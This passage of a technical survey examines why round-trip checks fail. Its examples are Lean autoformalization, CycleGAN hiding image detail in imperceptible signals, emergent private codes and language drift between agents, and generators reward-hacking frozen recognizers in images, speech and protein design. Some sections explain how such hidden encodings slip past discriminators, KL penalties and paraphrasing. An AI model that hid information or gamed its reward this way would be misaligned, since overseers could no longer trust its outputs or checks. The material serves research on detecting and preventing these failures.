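Mohammad and Sheikh give the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. A correct Lean version assumes that the set K is compact and nonempty and that the function f is continuous on K. It concludes that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as anywhere else in K.

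If the formal statement omits the assumption that the compact set K is nonempty, Lean still accepts it as well formed, but it is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no point at which a function could attain a maximum. A back-translator that recognises the theorem might well write "A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." This matches the original, which also didn't mention the empty set because mathematicians take the exception for granted. A judge comparing the two sentences would therefore have no reason to reject the formal statement.

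The same can happen when the original does state the hypothesis. A function that is continuous on a closed interval is also uniformly continuous there, but a function that is continuous on an open interval may not be. If the formal version drops "closed", a back-translator trained on the usual theorem may put the word back. Hiding the original from the back-translator offers less protection when the theorem is famous, because the theorem was probably in its training data.

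Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, so a valid proof would still establish the intended result. More often, though, the statement becomes unprovable or has a trivial counterexample. Changes that weaken a theorem are more dangerous because a proof can succeed without establishing the intended result. In the example above, swapping the order of two phrases gives "for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is always true because x can be y.

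One remedy, used in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), is to translate the formal version into English and then formalize it again, so that a solver can compare the two formal versions exactly. If the second version restored the missing assumption, the solver would detect the difference. On a separate measure, rules that failed this test changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed.

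Mohammad and Sheikh instead test the consequences of a statement. A language model lists facts that should or shouldn't follow from the original English, and Lean checks whether they follow from the formal version. This method caught 89.6% of altered statements at the same false-alarm rate.

Sometimes the original English statement is wrong. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a false bound on a Taylor approximation that a system had translated faithfully into Lean. Only a numerical check exposed the error. A round trip should pass such a statement, because the translation preserved its meaning, including the mistake.

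### The AI-written proofs of 2026

For several major results of 2026, the formal statement existed before the proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection that researchers at Google DeepMind started, which contains 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used the collection's statement, changing only technical details such as notation. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection also confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the solution of the Hopf problem. Fixing the statement in advance prevents a prover from adjusting the theorem to suit its proof, though the statement may still be wrong.

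Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Language models compare the statements with their sources, and automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. A surprisingly easy proof or disproof often reveals a faulty statement. Contributors also test new definitions by proving simple facts about them.

So far, 291 faulty statements have been corrected. In one, a definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also covered the coefficients above the polynomial's degree. Those are all zero, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy it. A back-translation such as "all coefficients are odd" would still have matched the intended meaning.

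An audit of 100 statements from an early release found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven had minor changes that made the problems no easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The maintainers therefore inspect any claimed solution to an open problem by hand, even after Lean accepts the proof.

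## How do generators hide information for the inverse model to read?

A generator can hide information in features of its output that people overlook, such as tiny differences in colour or the choice between two equally good words. This hidden code can develop during training without anyone designing it, because the round-trip reward doesn't depend on which part of the output the inverse model uses. Researchers have studied the effect most closely in CycleGAN and have found related behaviour in models that exchange sentences or invented symbols.

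### CycleGAN's training objective

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections of images. Suppose F turns aerial photographs (x) into maps (y), and G turns maps into photographs. Each collection's discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training combines two or three kinds of loss.

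The adversarial loss for maps is

E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(F(x)))].

The discriminator learns to raise this value, and F learns to lower it. G and the other discriminator have a matching loss for photographs. The cycle loss is the average pixel difference after a round trip in each direction,

E‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁,

and Zhu and colleagues gave it ten times the weight of the adversarial losses. For some tasks they added an identity loss,

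E‖F(y) − y‖₁ + E‖G(x) − x‖₁,

which penalizes F for changing an image that is already a map, and G for changing one that is already a photograph. Without it, the system often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, because the first two losses don't favour the original colours.

The cycle loss and the adversarial loss work better together than either does alone. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel as road, car, tree and so on. The system labelled 10% of pixels correctly with the cycle loss alone, 53% with the adversarial loss alone, and 58% with both. A system trained on matched pairs labelled 85% correctly.

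Zhu and colleagues noticed that photographs often came back from the round trip almost unchanged, even when the intermediate image was a map, which shows far less detail. They didn't explain how this was possible.

### Roof details that weren't on the map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it photographs it had not seen in training. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in exactly the right places in the photograph reconstructed from that map. Nearly every photograph they tried gave a similar result, as did other datasets.

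The grey area was not really uniform. When the researchers increased the contrast within small neighbourhoods of the map, a fine texture appeared that real maps did not have. To find out whether the inverse depended on this texture, they added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁.

Noise with a standard deviation of about 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, raised V almost to its maximum, though a viewer would not notice the change. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had little effect, even though roads, parks and buildings are themselves smooth features. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible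 map.

Chu and colleagues also added a tree to a photograph of a field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the inverse model produced a reconstruction with both trees. Each change spread far beyond the tree's position, but the inverse model could still draw a tree from the local part alone. Adding the same change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the generator was not simply using one fixed pattern per object.

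An image has a lot of room for hidden information. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If each could take either of two values that look the same to a viewer, the image could carry one extra bit per number, or about 25 kilobytes in total, which is enough for a small compressed photograph.

### Why training produces the signal

Photographs vary far more than maps (they have higher entropy), so a map with no hidden information can't identify the right photograph, as in the earlier example with a limit of 12.5%. The cycle loss still penalizes any detail missing from the reconstructed photograph. The adversarial loss penalizes maps that don't look real, which prevents F from drawing the details openly. F can keep both losses low by encoding the details in a faint signal.

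Chu and colleagues compare the process to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes an imperceptible change to a network's input in order to control its output. They chose a target photograph x*, started from an unrelated map, and searched for a map y that minimized

‖G(y) − x*‖.

A faint change to almost any map made G produce the chosen photograph, and the altered map looked the same as the original. The cycle loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, has nearly the same form as the objective used to search for that change, but training teaches F to produce a suitable map for every photograph, while the search finds one map at a time.

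G also changes during training. Because it is trained on the same cycle loss as F, it learns to respond more strongly to the faint signal, whereas the target of an ordinary attack would learn to resist it. Chu and colleagues report that the change needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank as training went on, but they give no figures.

The discriminator does little to stop the generator from hiding information. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) points out that the discriminator is never given a real map and a generated map of the same place. It can only check whether a map resembles the collection in general.

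### Does the hidden signal make the output worse?

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the hidden signal as letting CycleGAN meet the cycle requirement without learning the intended conversion. The map experiment does not quite establish this, because Chu and colleagues did not score the maps for accuracy. Bashkirova and colleagues provide a clearer example. They trained CycleGAN to label frames from a video-game driving scene, and it marked a car as part building and part tree, but converting the labels back into a frame still restored the car perfectly.

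Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used CycleGAN to generate microscope images of cell nuclei for training software that finds nuclei in real images. CycleGAN generated each image from a mask of random ellipses that specified where the nuclei should be. In one severe case, the image contained only one visible nucleus, but the inverse model recovered the full mask, with many nuclei, almost perfectly. A developer who trusted the round trip would have trained the software on images with wrong labels. The discriminator was unlikely to penalize this, since a microscope image with a few nuclei missing still looks real.

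Bashkirova and colleagues devised a test of how much the reconstruction depends on the hidden signal. Real label images use a small set of colours, one for each kind of object. They replaced every colour in a generated label image with the nearest one from this set, which keeps the labels but removes the faint variations, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. For CycleGAN on the video-game frames, it rose by 27.4, so the visible labels alone could not account for the quality of the reconstruction.

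### Disrupting the signal

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the intermediate image during training, before the inverse sees it:

‖G(F(x) + noise) − x‖₁.

A hidden signal no longer reduces the loss if noise destroys it. Bashkirova and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of about eight brightness levels on the video-game frames. The increase in reconstruction error dropped from 27.4 to 9.2, so the inverse depended much less on hidden variations. But labelling accuracy, averaged over the different kinds of object, improved only from 22.6% to 24.0%, compared with 40.4% for a system trained on matched pairs. Some of this small gain may have come from lowering the weight of the cycle loss, which they also did.

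A second defence added an extra discriminator, which received the original photograph and the reconstruction in random order and had to guess which was fake. This reduced the rise to 11.4. A little information still got through, such as road markings that the labels did not show.

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, reported a larger benefit on Cityscapes. Their generator learned from both human labels and the round trip, and it output 20 scores per pixel, one for each kind of object. Without noise, adding the round trip slightly lowered accuracy, measured by how well the labelled regions overlap the true ones, from 40.2 to 39.4. When they rounded each score to one of four levels before the return trip, accuracy rose to 45.1, and the system began to recognize traffic signs, buses and trains that it had missed.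 Rounding to two levels reduced accuracy to 7.7.

The results don't fully support Löhdefink and Fingscheidt's inference from the improvement that rounding had removed the hidden signal. Even after rounding, twenty scores with four possible levels each can carry 40 bits per pixel, well above the 24 bits in a pixel of the original photograph. The reconstructed photographs were also almost as accurate as before (25.30 decibels instead of 25.37), although the labels alone don't give details such as the colour of a car. Random noise had less consistent effects than rounding. Accuracy varied between 38.7 and 42.1 as the noise increased, with no clear pattern, which suggests that chance also affected accuracy.

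Since the signal Chu and colleagues found was fine-grained, another option is to blur it away. Utz and colleagues removed the upper half of the spatial frequencies, which carry the finest detail, from the copy of the image given to the inverse model. The discriminator still judged the unfiltered image. The table compares this filter with Gaussian noise and with a denoising network that other researchers proposed in 2019. It gives F1 scores for software trained to detect nuclei on the synthetic images and tested on real ones. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of nuclei that are detected. The strict test requires a closer match in shape.

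| Synthetic images from | Varied nuclei | Varied, strict | Uniform nuclei | Uniform, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 68.6 | 43.3 | 92.1 | 77.3 |
| With noise | 50.3 | 44.5 | 79.1 | 61.1 |
| With denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 | 90.3 | 82.6 |
| With low-pass filter | 74.0 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 85.7 |

The filter gave the best score in three of the four tests. With it, the researchers no longer saw nuclei in the returned mask that were missing from the image. Noise made training unstable, and its scores had a standard deviation of between 28 and 52 points across three repetitions.

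Blocking the hidden signal made the round trip a better check on the generator, but the images still did not match the original masks. The generator continued to leave out or alter some of the nuclei, and the returned mask now showed this correctly. Utz and colleagues therefore labelled each synthetic image with the returned mask and discarded the original mask.

A filter also targets only the signal that researchers have already found. If the filter is part of training, a generator can in principle learn to hide information in whatever variation still passes through.

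### Giving the missing information its own channel

Chu and colleagues suggested a different approach, attaching an extra channel to the map to carry details of the photograph that would otherwise be hidden in the map itself. Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018) built a similar system in *Augmented CycleGAN* and tested it on photographs of shoes and outline drawings, which do not show the shoes' colour. One network draws the outline, and another takes the shoe photograph and the outline and produces a short list of numbers describing what the outline leaves out. The return generator receives the outline and the numbers. A discriminator is used to make the numbers resemble random noise, so that users can later supply random numbers to get shoes in different styles from one drawing.

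The Augmented CycleGAN paper compared its model with a version of CycleGAN that received random numbers but had no network to record the missing details. That version could still reconstruct shoes perfectly. It drew a variety of shoes from the dataset's outlines as the random numbers changed, but it drew the same shoe every time from an outline it had generated itself, so its own outlines must have contained the shoe's colour. Augmented CycleGAN drew varied shoes from both kinds of outline, and its reconstructions were less sensitive to noise in the outline.

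The extra channel removes most of the reason to hide anything, but the round-trip score no longer indicates how much a person could learn from the outline. A perfect reconstruction shows only that the outline and the list of numbers together are enough to reconstruct the original.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the same principle to solve a different problem. Maps often contain place names, which aerial photographs don't show. A generator trained on such maps may add invented names to its own, because the discriminator was also trained on maps with names. When CycleGAN translates a map into a photograph and back, it has to recover the original names from the photograph, so it hides them there.

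StegoGAN makes this transfer explicit, as follows.

1. On a trip from map to photograph and back, a small network gives every internal feature of the map a score between 0 and 1 for having no counterpart in photographs.
2. The system draws the photograph only from the features that do have a counterpart.
3. It adds noise to the photograph to destroy any hidden signal, and passes the set-aside features, such as the names, directly to the generator that redraws the map.
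4. On trips that start from a photograph, the map generator also receives set-aside features from a real map during training. It can satisfy the discriminator with these, so it has no need to invent names.
5. After training, the system makes maps without the set-aside features, and the maps have no names.

On French maps, 66.1% of StegoGAN's pixels closely matched the true map, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN and 54.5% for the best of the other systems. In the most important test, the researchers trained each system on healthy brain scans of one type and on brain scans of a second type, 60% of which showed tumours, then had it convert healthy scans. An automatic detector found false tumours in 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels from CycleGAN and 1.1 of every 10,000 from StegoGAN.

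This method needs a penalty for setting too much aside. Without it, the network could send everything through the side route, and the generated images became much less realistic. What counts as having no counterpart is also partly a matter of judgement. In one version of StegoGAN, the network set aside rivers and main roads as well as names, probably because rivers and main roads look so different from one photograph to another.

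The most direct solution is to drop the impossible round trip, from photograph to map and back, and keep only the one from map to photograph and back, which a correct system can complete. Wu and colleagues cite two systems that do this. But nothing then checks whether the map left out a building.

### Diffusion models

It is less clear whether newer image generators hide information in the same way. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. CycleDiffusion converts an image by running a diffusion model of the first collection in reverse to turn the image into noise, then using a model of the second collection to turn that noise into a new image. The process is approximately reversible, so it needs no cycle loss, and training therefore doesn't reward hiding details. But a reversible process can preserve details of the original in the output whether or not anyone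 can see them, so a good reconstruction is even weaker evidence of a correct conversion.

In *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining*, Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026) compared CycleDiffusion with CycleGAN and four other systems on images of mouse liver. The systems converted images of tissue with a routine stain into images with a stain that shows collagen, a sign of scarring. The average error in the proportion of collagen was 0.008 for the best CycleGAN and 0.051 for the best CycleDiffusion. CycleGAN's error rose to 0.049 with a smaller network and 0.085 with a larger one, while the scores for structural and visual similarity barely changed. The study measured only the accuracy of the output, on five test animals, and finding a hidden signal would require something like the noise test of Chu and colleagues.

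### Invented symbols

When the intermediate output is text, the generator can hide information only in the choice and order of the words, because text doesn't allow the faint variations that an image does. Experiments with very simple languages show how such a code can develop.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained two neural networks to play a guessing game. The game used 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One network, the answerer, saw an object, and the other, the questioner, had to identify two of its properties, such as colour and shape. They exchanged single symbols over two rounds. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and both networks received the same reward, which depended only on whether the questioner's final guess was right.

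With 64 symbols each, the networks solved the training examples almost perfectly. The answerer mostly sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object regardless of the questions, as if both networks had memorized a codebook. Some objects had several codes. The networks had a success rate of 25.6% on combinations of properties that were not in the training data, because those objects had no entry in the codebook.

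Kottur and colleagues then reduced the questioner's vocabulary to three symbols, one for each type of property, and the answerer's to 12, one for each colour, shape and style. The resulting language was still very hard to interpret, even though these vocabulary sizes seem ideal for a sensible one. The meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on its first, and the same symbol described different properties in different tasks. Two rounds with 12 symbols allow 144 different messages, while each task has only 16 possible answers, so the agents were under no pressure to use the symbols consistently.

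A regular language appeared only after two further restrictions. The researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols, which left exactly 16 messages for 16 answers. They also erased its memory between rounds, so that a symbol could not mean one thing in the first round and another in the second. The questioner then used one symbol to ask about colour, another about shape and a third about style. When asked about colour, the answerer always used the same symbol for blue.

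Training rewards were close to perfect in all these settings, so nobody could tell from the reward whether the agents were using a private codebook or a regular language. Even the regular language was meaningless to an outsider until Kottur and colleagues worked out what each symbol stood for.

### When English stops being English

Models that start with a human language use words that already have meanings, but training on a shared task can erode those meanings, as it did in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. The agents were two small translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. The second learned at the same time, by ordinary supervised training on the English it received. The first model's incentive is the same as with a co-trained inverse,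 although this isn't a full round trip, because the goal is a German sentence instead of the original French one.

The table gives BLEU scores for the English in the middle and for the final German.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the English-to-German model trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With a reward for matching a picture | 14.2 | 26.2 |
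| With a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With both rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without a constraint, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose. Most of that rise came from training the second model, which by itself brought the German score to 22.4. Changing the English added only 2.1 points, but those points are evidence that the second model could use the altered English better than the original, as one would expect if the English contained a hidden encoding.

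The messages also tended to become very long and repeat the same word many times, because nothing rewarded the first model for ending a sentence. The researchers had to limit each English message to the length of the French sentence.

In this experiment, both constraints improved the English, and they also improved the German translations, possibly because the second model had learned from real English before joint training began. The English score also depended on the text used to train the fluency model. The fluency scores above come from a model trained on Wikipedia articles. With the picture reward and a fluency model trained on picture captions, which resemble the sentences in the task, the English score was 26.2, only one point below its starting value.

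The paper illustrates the constraints with a message about two elephants and a lion. An unconstrained model might send "floopy globber". A model rewarded only for fluency might send "democracy is a political system", which is fluent English and would work just as well if the other model had learned what it stood for. This kind of message is more worrying than gibberish for anyone who has to read it, because nothing about it looks wrong. Requiring the sentence to match a picture of the animals rules it out.

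### Conditions that favour hidden encodings

A code such as the one about democracy works only if the inverse learns it, which requires training the inverse along with the generator. An inverse that shares the generator's weights counts as co-trained. If the inverse is frozen, the generator has to rely on associations that the inverse already has. Freezing doesn't remove every risk, since Chu and colleagues could control a fixed copy of G with changes too faint to see, although G's earlier training had made it unusually sensitive.

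Text has much less spare capacity for hidden information than images do. A paragraph with 50 places where either of two words would do can carry 50 extra bits, a tiny fraction of the 196,608 in the image example. But 50 bits are enough to pick out one of about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, so text's smaller capacity is reassuring only when the inverse model needs a lot of missing detail to reconstruct the input.

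**A task that should lose information** gives the generator a reason to hide it, but generators may hide information even without such a task. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose, a task in which each image has exactly one correct counterpart. The system still became sensitive to faint noise. Adding noise during training, with the weight of the cycle loss unchanged, reduced the sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 and the squared error of the conversion from 32.5 to 22.2. A hidden signal may be easier to learn than the correct conversion.

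**Weak ties to normal usage.** A KL penalty is usually used to keep a language model close to normal usage. It is stricter than a reward for fluency because the reference model also sees the input, so it gives a very low probability to a sentence about democracy as a translation of one about elephants. The penalty is much less effective against a code that uses only natural phrasings. Suppose eight inputs should all produce the same message, and the reference model would phrase it in any of eight ways with equal probability. If the generator learns to use a different phrasing for each input, its KL divergence from the reference model is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the inverse model learns the code, the likelihood reward also rises by 3 bits. With a penalty weight of β, the net gain is 3 − 3β bits, so the code raises the total reward whenever β is below 1. At β = 0.1, the net gain is 2.7 bits.

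Paraphrasing the message before the inverse model reads it would remove this kind of code, much as adding noise removes the faint signal in a map, but it would not remove a code that gives whole sentences a private meaning. A good paraphrase of the sentence about democracy would keep its subject, and so would also keep the private meaning attached to it.

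## How do generators exploit the errors of a fixed recognizer?

Most hidden encodings arise when the generator and the inverse model learn a private code together, and freezing the inverse model prevents this. But a frozen model still makes mistakes, and training a generator against it is in effect a search for those mistakes. In experiments on images, speech and proteins, generators have learned to produce outputs that score well but fail laboratory tests or are rejected by human judges.

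A recognizer's score for an output y has two parts:

score(y) = quality(y) + error(y).

Training rewards the generator for the recognizer's whole score, including any error in it. The errors are small on ordinary outputs because the recognizer learned from ordinary examples. Outputs that the recognizer scores far too high are rare at first, but they get high rewards, so training makes them more common.

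A score can also rise while something the recognizer doesn't measure gets worse. For example, a speech recognizer may correctly transcribe a monotonous voice that listeners dislike. A more accurate recognizer would make fewer errors for a generator to exploit, but it still wouldn't penalize the monotony. Both problems affect any fixed model that supplies a reward, so experiments with object detectors and models of human preference are also relevant to frozen inverse models.

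### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a round-trip reward. LLaVA, an early vision-language model, answered the question "what is happening in this image?", and BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, compared the answer with the prompt. The pictures came to match prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the generator had never drawn successfully before. They also became more like cartoons, although the researchers hadn't rewarded any style. The researchers suggest that the generator's original training data may have shown animals doing such things mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily.

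When the prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to add text to the image. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, which led LLaVA to misidentify the number as six. This is a typographic attack, in which written words override what a picture shows. Black and colleagues give this as an example and don't report how often it happened.

The misspelled words convey the number in the prompt, so the information bound still holds. The inverse recovers the input correctly, but from a picture nobody wanted. Unlike a co-trained code, this trick relies on an ability LLaVA already had, and anyone who looks at the picture can see it.

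### Stronger recognizers

In *PromptEcho*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-32B, a much stronger vision-language model than LLaVA, which is now several generations old. Like Huang and colleagues, they rewarded each picture by the average log-probability of the prompt's words. They trained the image generator Z-Image on about 100,000 detailed captions. Gemini 3 Flash, a model from a different company, compared pictures made before and after training. It chose the new picture in 61.5% of cases and the old one in 34.7%, a net gain of 26.8 points. With a recognizer a quarter of the size, the net gain was 18.3 points.

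How the recognizer scored pictures mattered more than its size. When the researchers asked the same large model to rate each picture, training left the generator slightly worse than before (−3.3 points). The model often gave every picture for a prompt the same rating, which left the generator no difference to learn from.

Z-Image's counting score on GenEval also rose from 75% to 85%. GenEval counts objects with a detector, so writing "six" on a picture wouldn't raise the score, and the gain is good evidence that the generator drew the right number more often. However, the Gemini comparison wouldn't have revealed any damage to aesthetics or realism, because the judge was instructed to ignore both.

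Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) also found such damage in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro with three kinds of reward: HPS, a model of human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and a multimodal language model fine-tuned to check whether a picture matches its prompt. Training on HPS produced garish colours, while the other two rewards led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Under all three, the pictures contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

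To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had judged one clean and the other distorted. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, just over half. The detector scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs, and the multimodal model did so in 149. A distorted racket is still recognizable as a racket, so a reward for recognizable objects does little to train the generator to draw it properly.

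Rewards for written text cause a related problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw signs with given words on them and used a text-reading program as the inverse. The reward was

r = max(1 − e/n, 0),

where e is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the text it read into the requested text, and n is the length of the requested text. Accuracy rose from 59% to over 90%. *GDRO* (2026), which introduces a competing method, found that Flow-GRPO made the letters larger, bolder and straighter while other parts of the scene disappeared. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes text taking up more and more of the picture until image quality collapsed. The program reads these signs correctly, so a better text reader would not solve the problem.

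Even a recognizer that makes almost no mistakes doesn't check everything about a picture. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned recognizer with programs that examine pixels directly. The prompts described arrangements of coloured circles, squares and triangles, and the programs checked the number, colour, size and position of the shapes. Training raised the share of fully correct pictures from 2.8% to 28.3%. The skills carried over to ordinary prompts, where people preferred the trained model's pictures with a win rate of 71.6%. But the trained model also drew a vase as a flat, unshaded shape, and its scores on two automatic measures of visual appeal fell slightly. Adding prompts about real objects to the training, with a reward based on a learned model, restored the shading.

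### Clear but monotonous speech

A speech synthesizer that trains on a speech recognizer's score makes a round trip from text to sound and back. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, tested this on Korean call-centre speech. Prosody means the melody and rhythm of speech. They started from a synthesizer that had learned from 36,000 hours of Korean and then from 18 hours of one woman's work conversations. Their GRPO reward was a weighted harmonic mean,

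R = 1 / (0.6/U₁ + 0.4/U₂), with U₁ = 1 − tanh(τ₁c) and U₂ = exp(−ℓ/τ₂).

Here c is the character error rate (the recognizer's mistakes per character of the original text), ℓ is an average negative log-likelihood, and the two τs are scaling constants. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a good likelihood can't make up for unclear speech. Neither part measures pitch.

Twenty-seven listeners then compared pairs of anonymous recordings and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow. The researchers converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

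| System | Character errors (%) | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.9 | 1150 |
| Recognition reward | 2.2 | 754 |
| Recognition and speaker similarity | 42.6 | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.8 | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.6 | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.3 | 1064 |

The recognition reward removed about seven errors per thousand characters, but the voice became nearly monotone. The original voice's lead of 396 points on the usual Elo scale means listeners would prefer it about nine times in ten. The synthesizer lost its variation in pitch because the recognizer can identify the words without it.

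Shin and colleagues tried to restore natural pitch by also rewarding similarity to the original speaker's voice, as scored by a second recognizer. The similarity score rose, but the pitch remained unnatural, and the added reward caused a new problem where the synthesizer often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

Training on human preferences worked better. In each of three rounds, people compared 200 pairs of recordings from the current model, and DPO then trained the model on their choices. The second round's model received the highest rating of all, but it was only 40 points above the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. The first round started from the original synthesizer, and each later round started from the previous round's model. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred human judgments can avoid the damage, but it didn't test whether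 they can repair it, because no round started from the monotonous voice.

A more recent system, *M5-TTS* (2026), assigns each recognition error to the part of the audio where it occurred, instead of basing a reward on the whole utterance's error rate. It also adds separate rewards for speaker similarity and pauses. This limits how much the recognizer can change parts of the speech it already recognizes correctly, though measuring the effect on pitch would require a listening test.

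### Protein sequences optimized against a structure predictor

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence and estimates how confident the prediction is. Wicky, Milles and colleagues used AlphaFold2 to design ring-shaped groups of identical proteins in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (2022). They started from a random sequence and repeatedly changed it, running AlphaFold2 on each new version. The search favoured changes that made the prediction more confident and the ring more symmetrical, and it typically settled on a structure within a few hundred steps.

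The researchers then had bacteria produce 150 of the designs that AlphaFold2 rated highly. Almost none yielded much soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. A few were slightly soluble, but none of these passed both tests of whether the protein had the intended structure.

For the second attempt, Wicky and colleagues kept the predicted shapes and discarded the sequences. A separate model, ProteinMPNN, generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and they used AlphaFold2 to check whether each sequence would fold back into that shape. This is a round trip from shape to sequence and back, but they used the score only as a filter. Of 96 sequences that passed, 71 produced plenty of soluble protein, with a median of 247 milligrams per litre. (*Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, by Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022),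 gives the number as 73.) At least 21 formed groups of the right size in the most exact test, and the seven crystal structures they obtained differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

The original search had therefore found workable shapes but unworkable sequences. Wicky and colleagues suspect that it produced adversarial examples, inputs that a network confidently classifies for reasons unrelated to the real world. Results from a second predictor, an updated RoseTTAFold, support this. It confidently predicted structures for almost all of ProteinMPNN's sequences but for only a minority of the original ones.

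### Selecting with a score and optimizing against it

Both experiments used AlphaFold2's judgment, but in the first it guided every step of the search, while in the second it chose among finished candidates. Suppose a generator produces a certain artifact once in a million outputs, and the recognizer always gives it the top score. If a developer samples N outputs and keeps the best, the chance of keeping the artifact is

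1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np,

where p is the artifact's original probability. With 48 candidates the chance is below 0.005%, however badly the recognizer misjudges the artifact. Selection can only choose from what the generator already produces.

An optimizer can gradually build a sequence that misleads the predictor. Suppose one random change in ten exploits the predictor a little more, and ten such changes mislead it completely. Ten random changes made together would all do this about once in ten billion attempts, but a search that keeps each successful change needs to try only about 100 changes. Wicky and colleagues give a similar explanation, contrasting the dozens of evaluations in their second method with the hundreds in their first.

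Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty falls between the two. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal solution can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, compared with 48 in the example above. Without a penalty, the factor has no fixed limit.

The protein experiments don't isolate this effect, because the source of the sequences changed too. ProteinMPNN was trained on real proteins, so its sequences were realistic before they were run through AlphaFold2. In another experiment, Dauparas and colleagues used ring-shaped designs from Rosetta, an older physics-based program. Forty per cent of Rosetta's own sequences were soluble, compared with 88% of ProteinMPNN's. Rosetta's sequences had not been optimized against AlphaFold2, so much of the improvement in the first comparison may also come from ProteinMPNN itself.

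Direct optimization sometimes works. According to the review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, an earlier search against a different predictor, trRosetta, produced 62 soluble proteins out of 129.

Selection can't separate good designs from bad ones when the recognizer scores them all highly. In *Stabilizing Plasmodium falciparum proteins for small molecule drug discovery*, AlphaFold2 gave high confidence scores to every ProteinMPNN redesign, including those that later performed badly. Selection also can't help when the target itself is an artifact. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* describes coiled designs that scored well but failed in the laboratory, possibly because no sequence could fold into the predicted shapes. Some of those searches had settled within five generations, which seemed promising at the time.

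Repeated selection is a form of optimization. If developers keep the highest-scoring tenth of outputs, retrain the generator on them and sample again, an artifact can become up to ten times as common in each round. An artifact that starts in one in a million outputs could appear in most of them after six rounds.

### How well the defences work

**Several recognizers.** Hong and colleagues trained the larger version of Janus-Pro with different combinations of rewards. They made one new reward to detect distortions by tuning the instructions to a vision-language model on about 200 labelled pictures. This reward identified the clean picture in 80% of their pairs. GPT-4o graded pictures from each trained generator, with these results out of 100:

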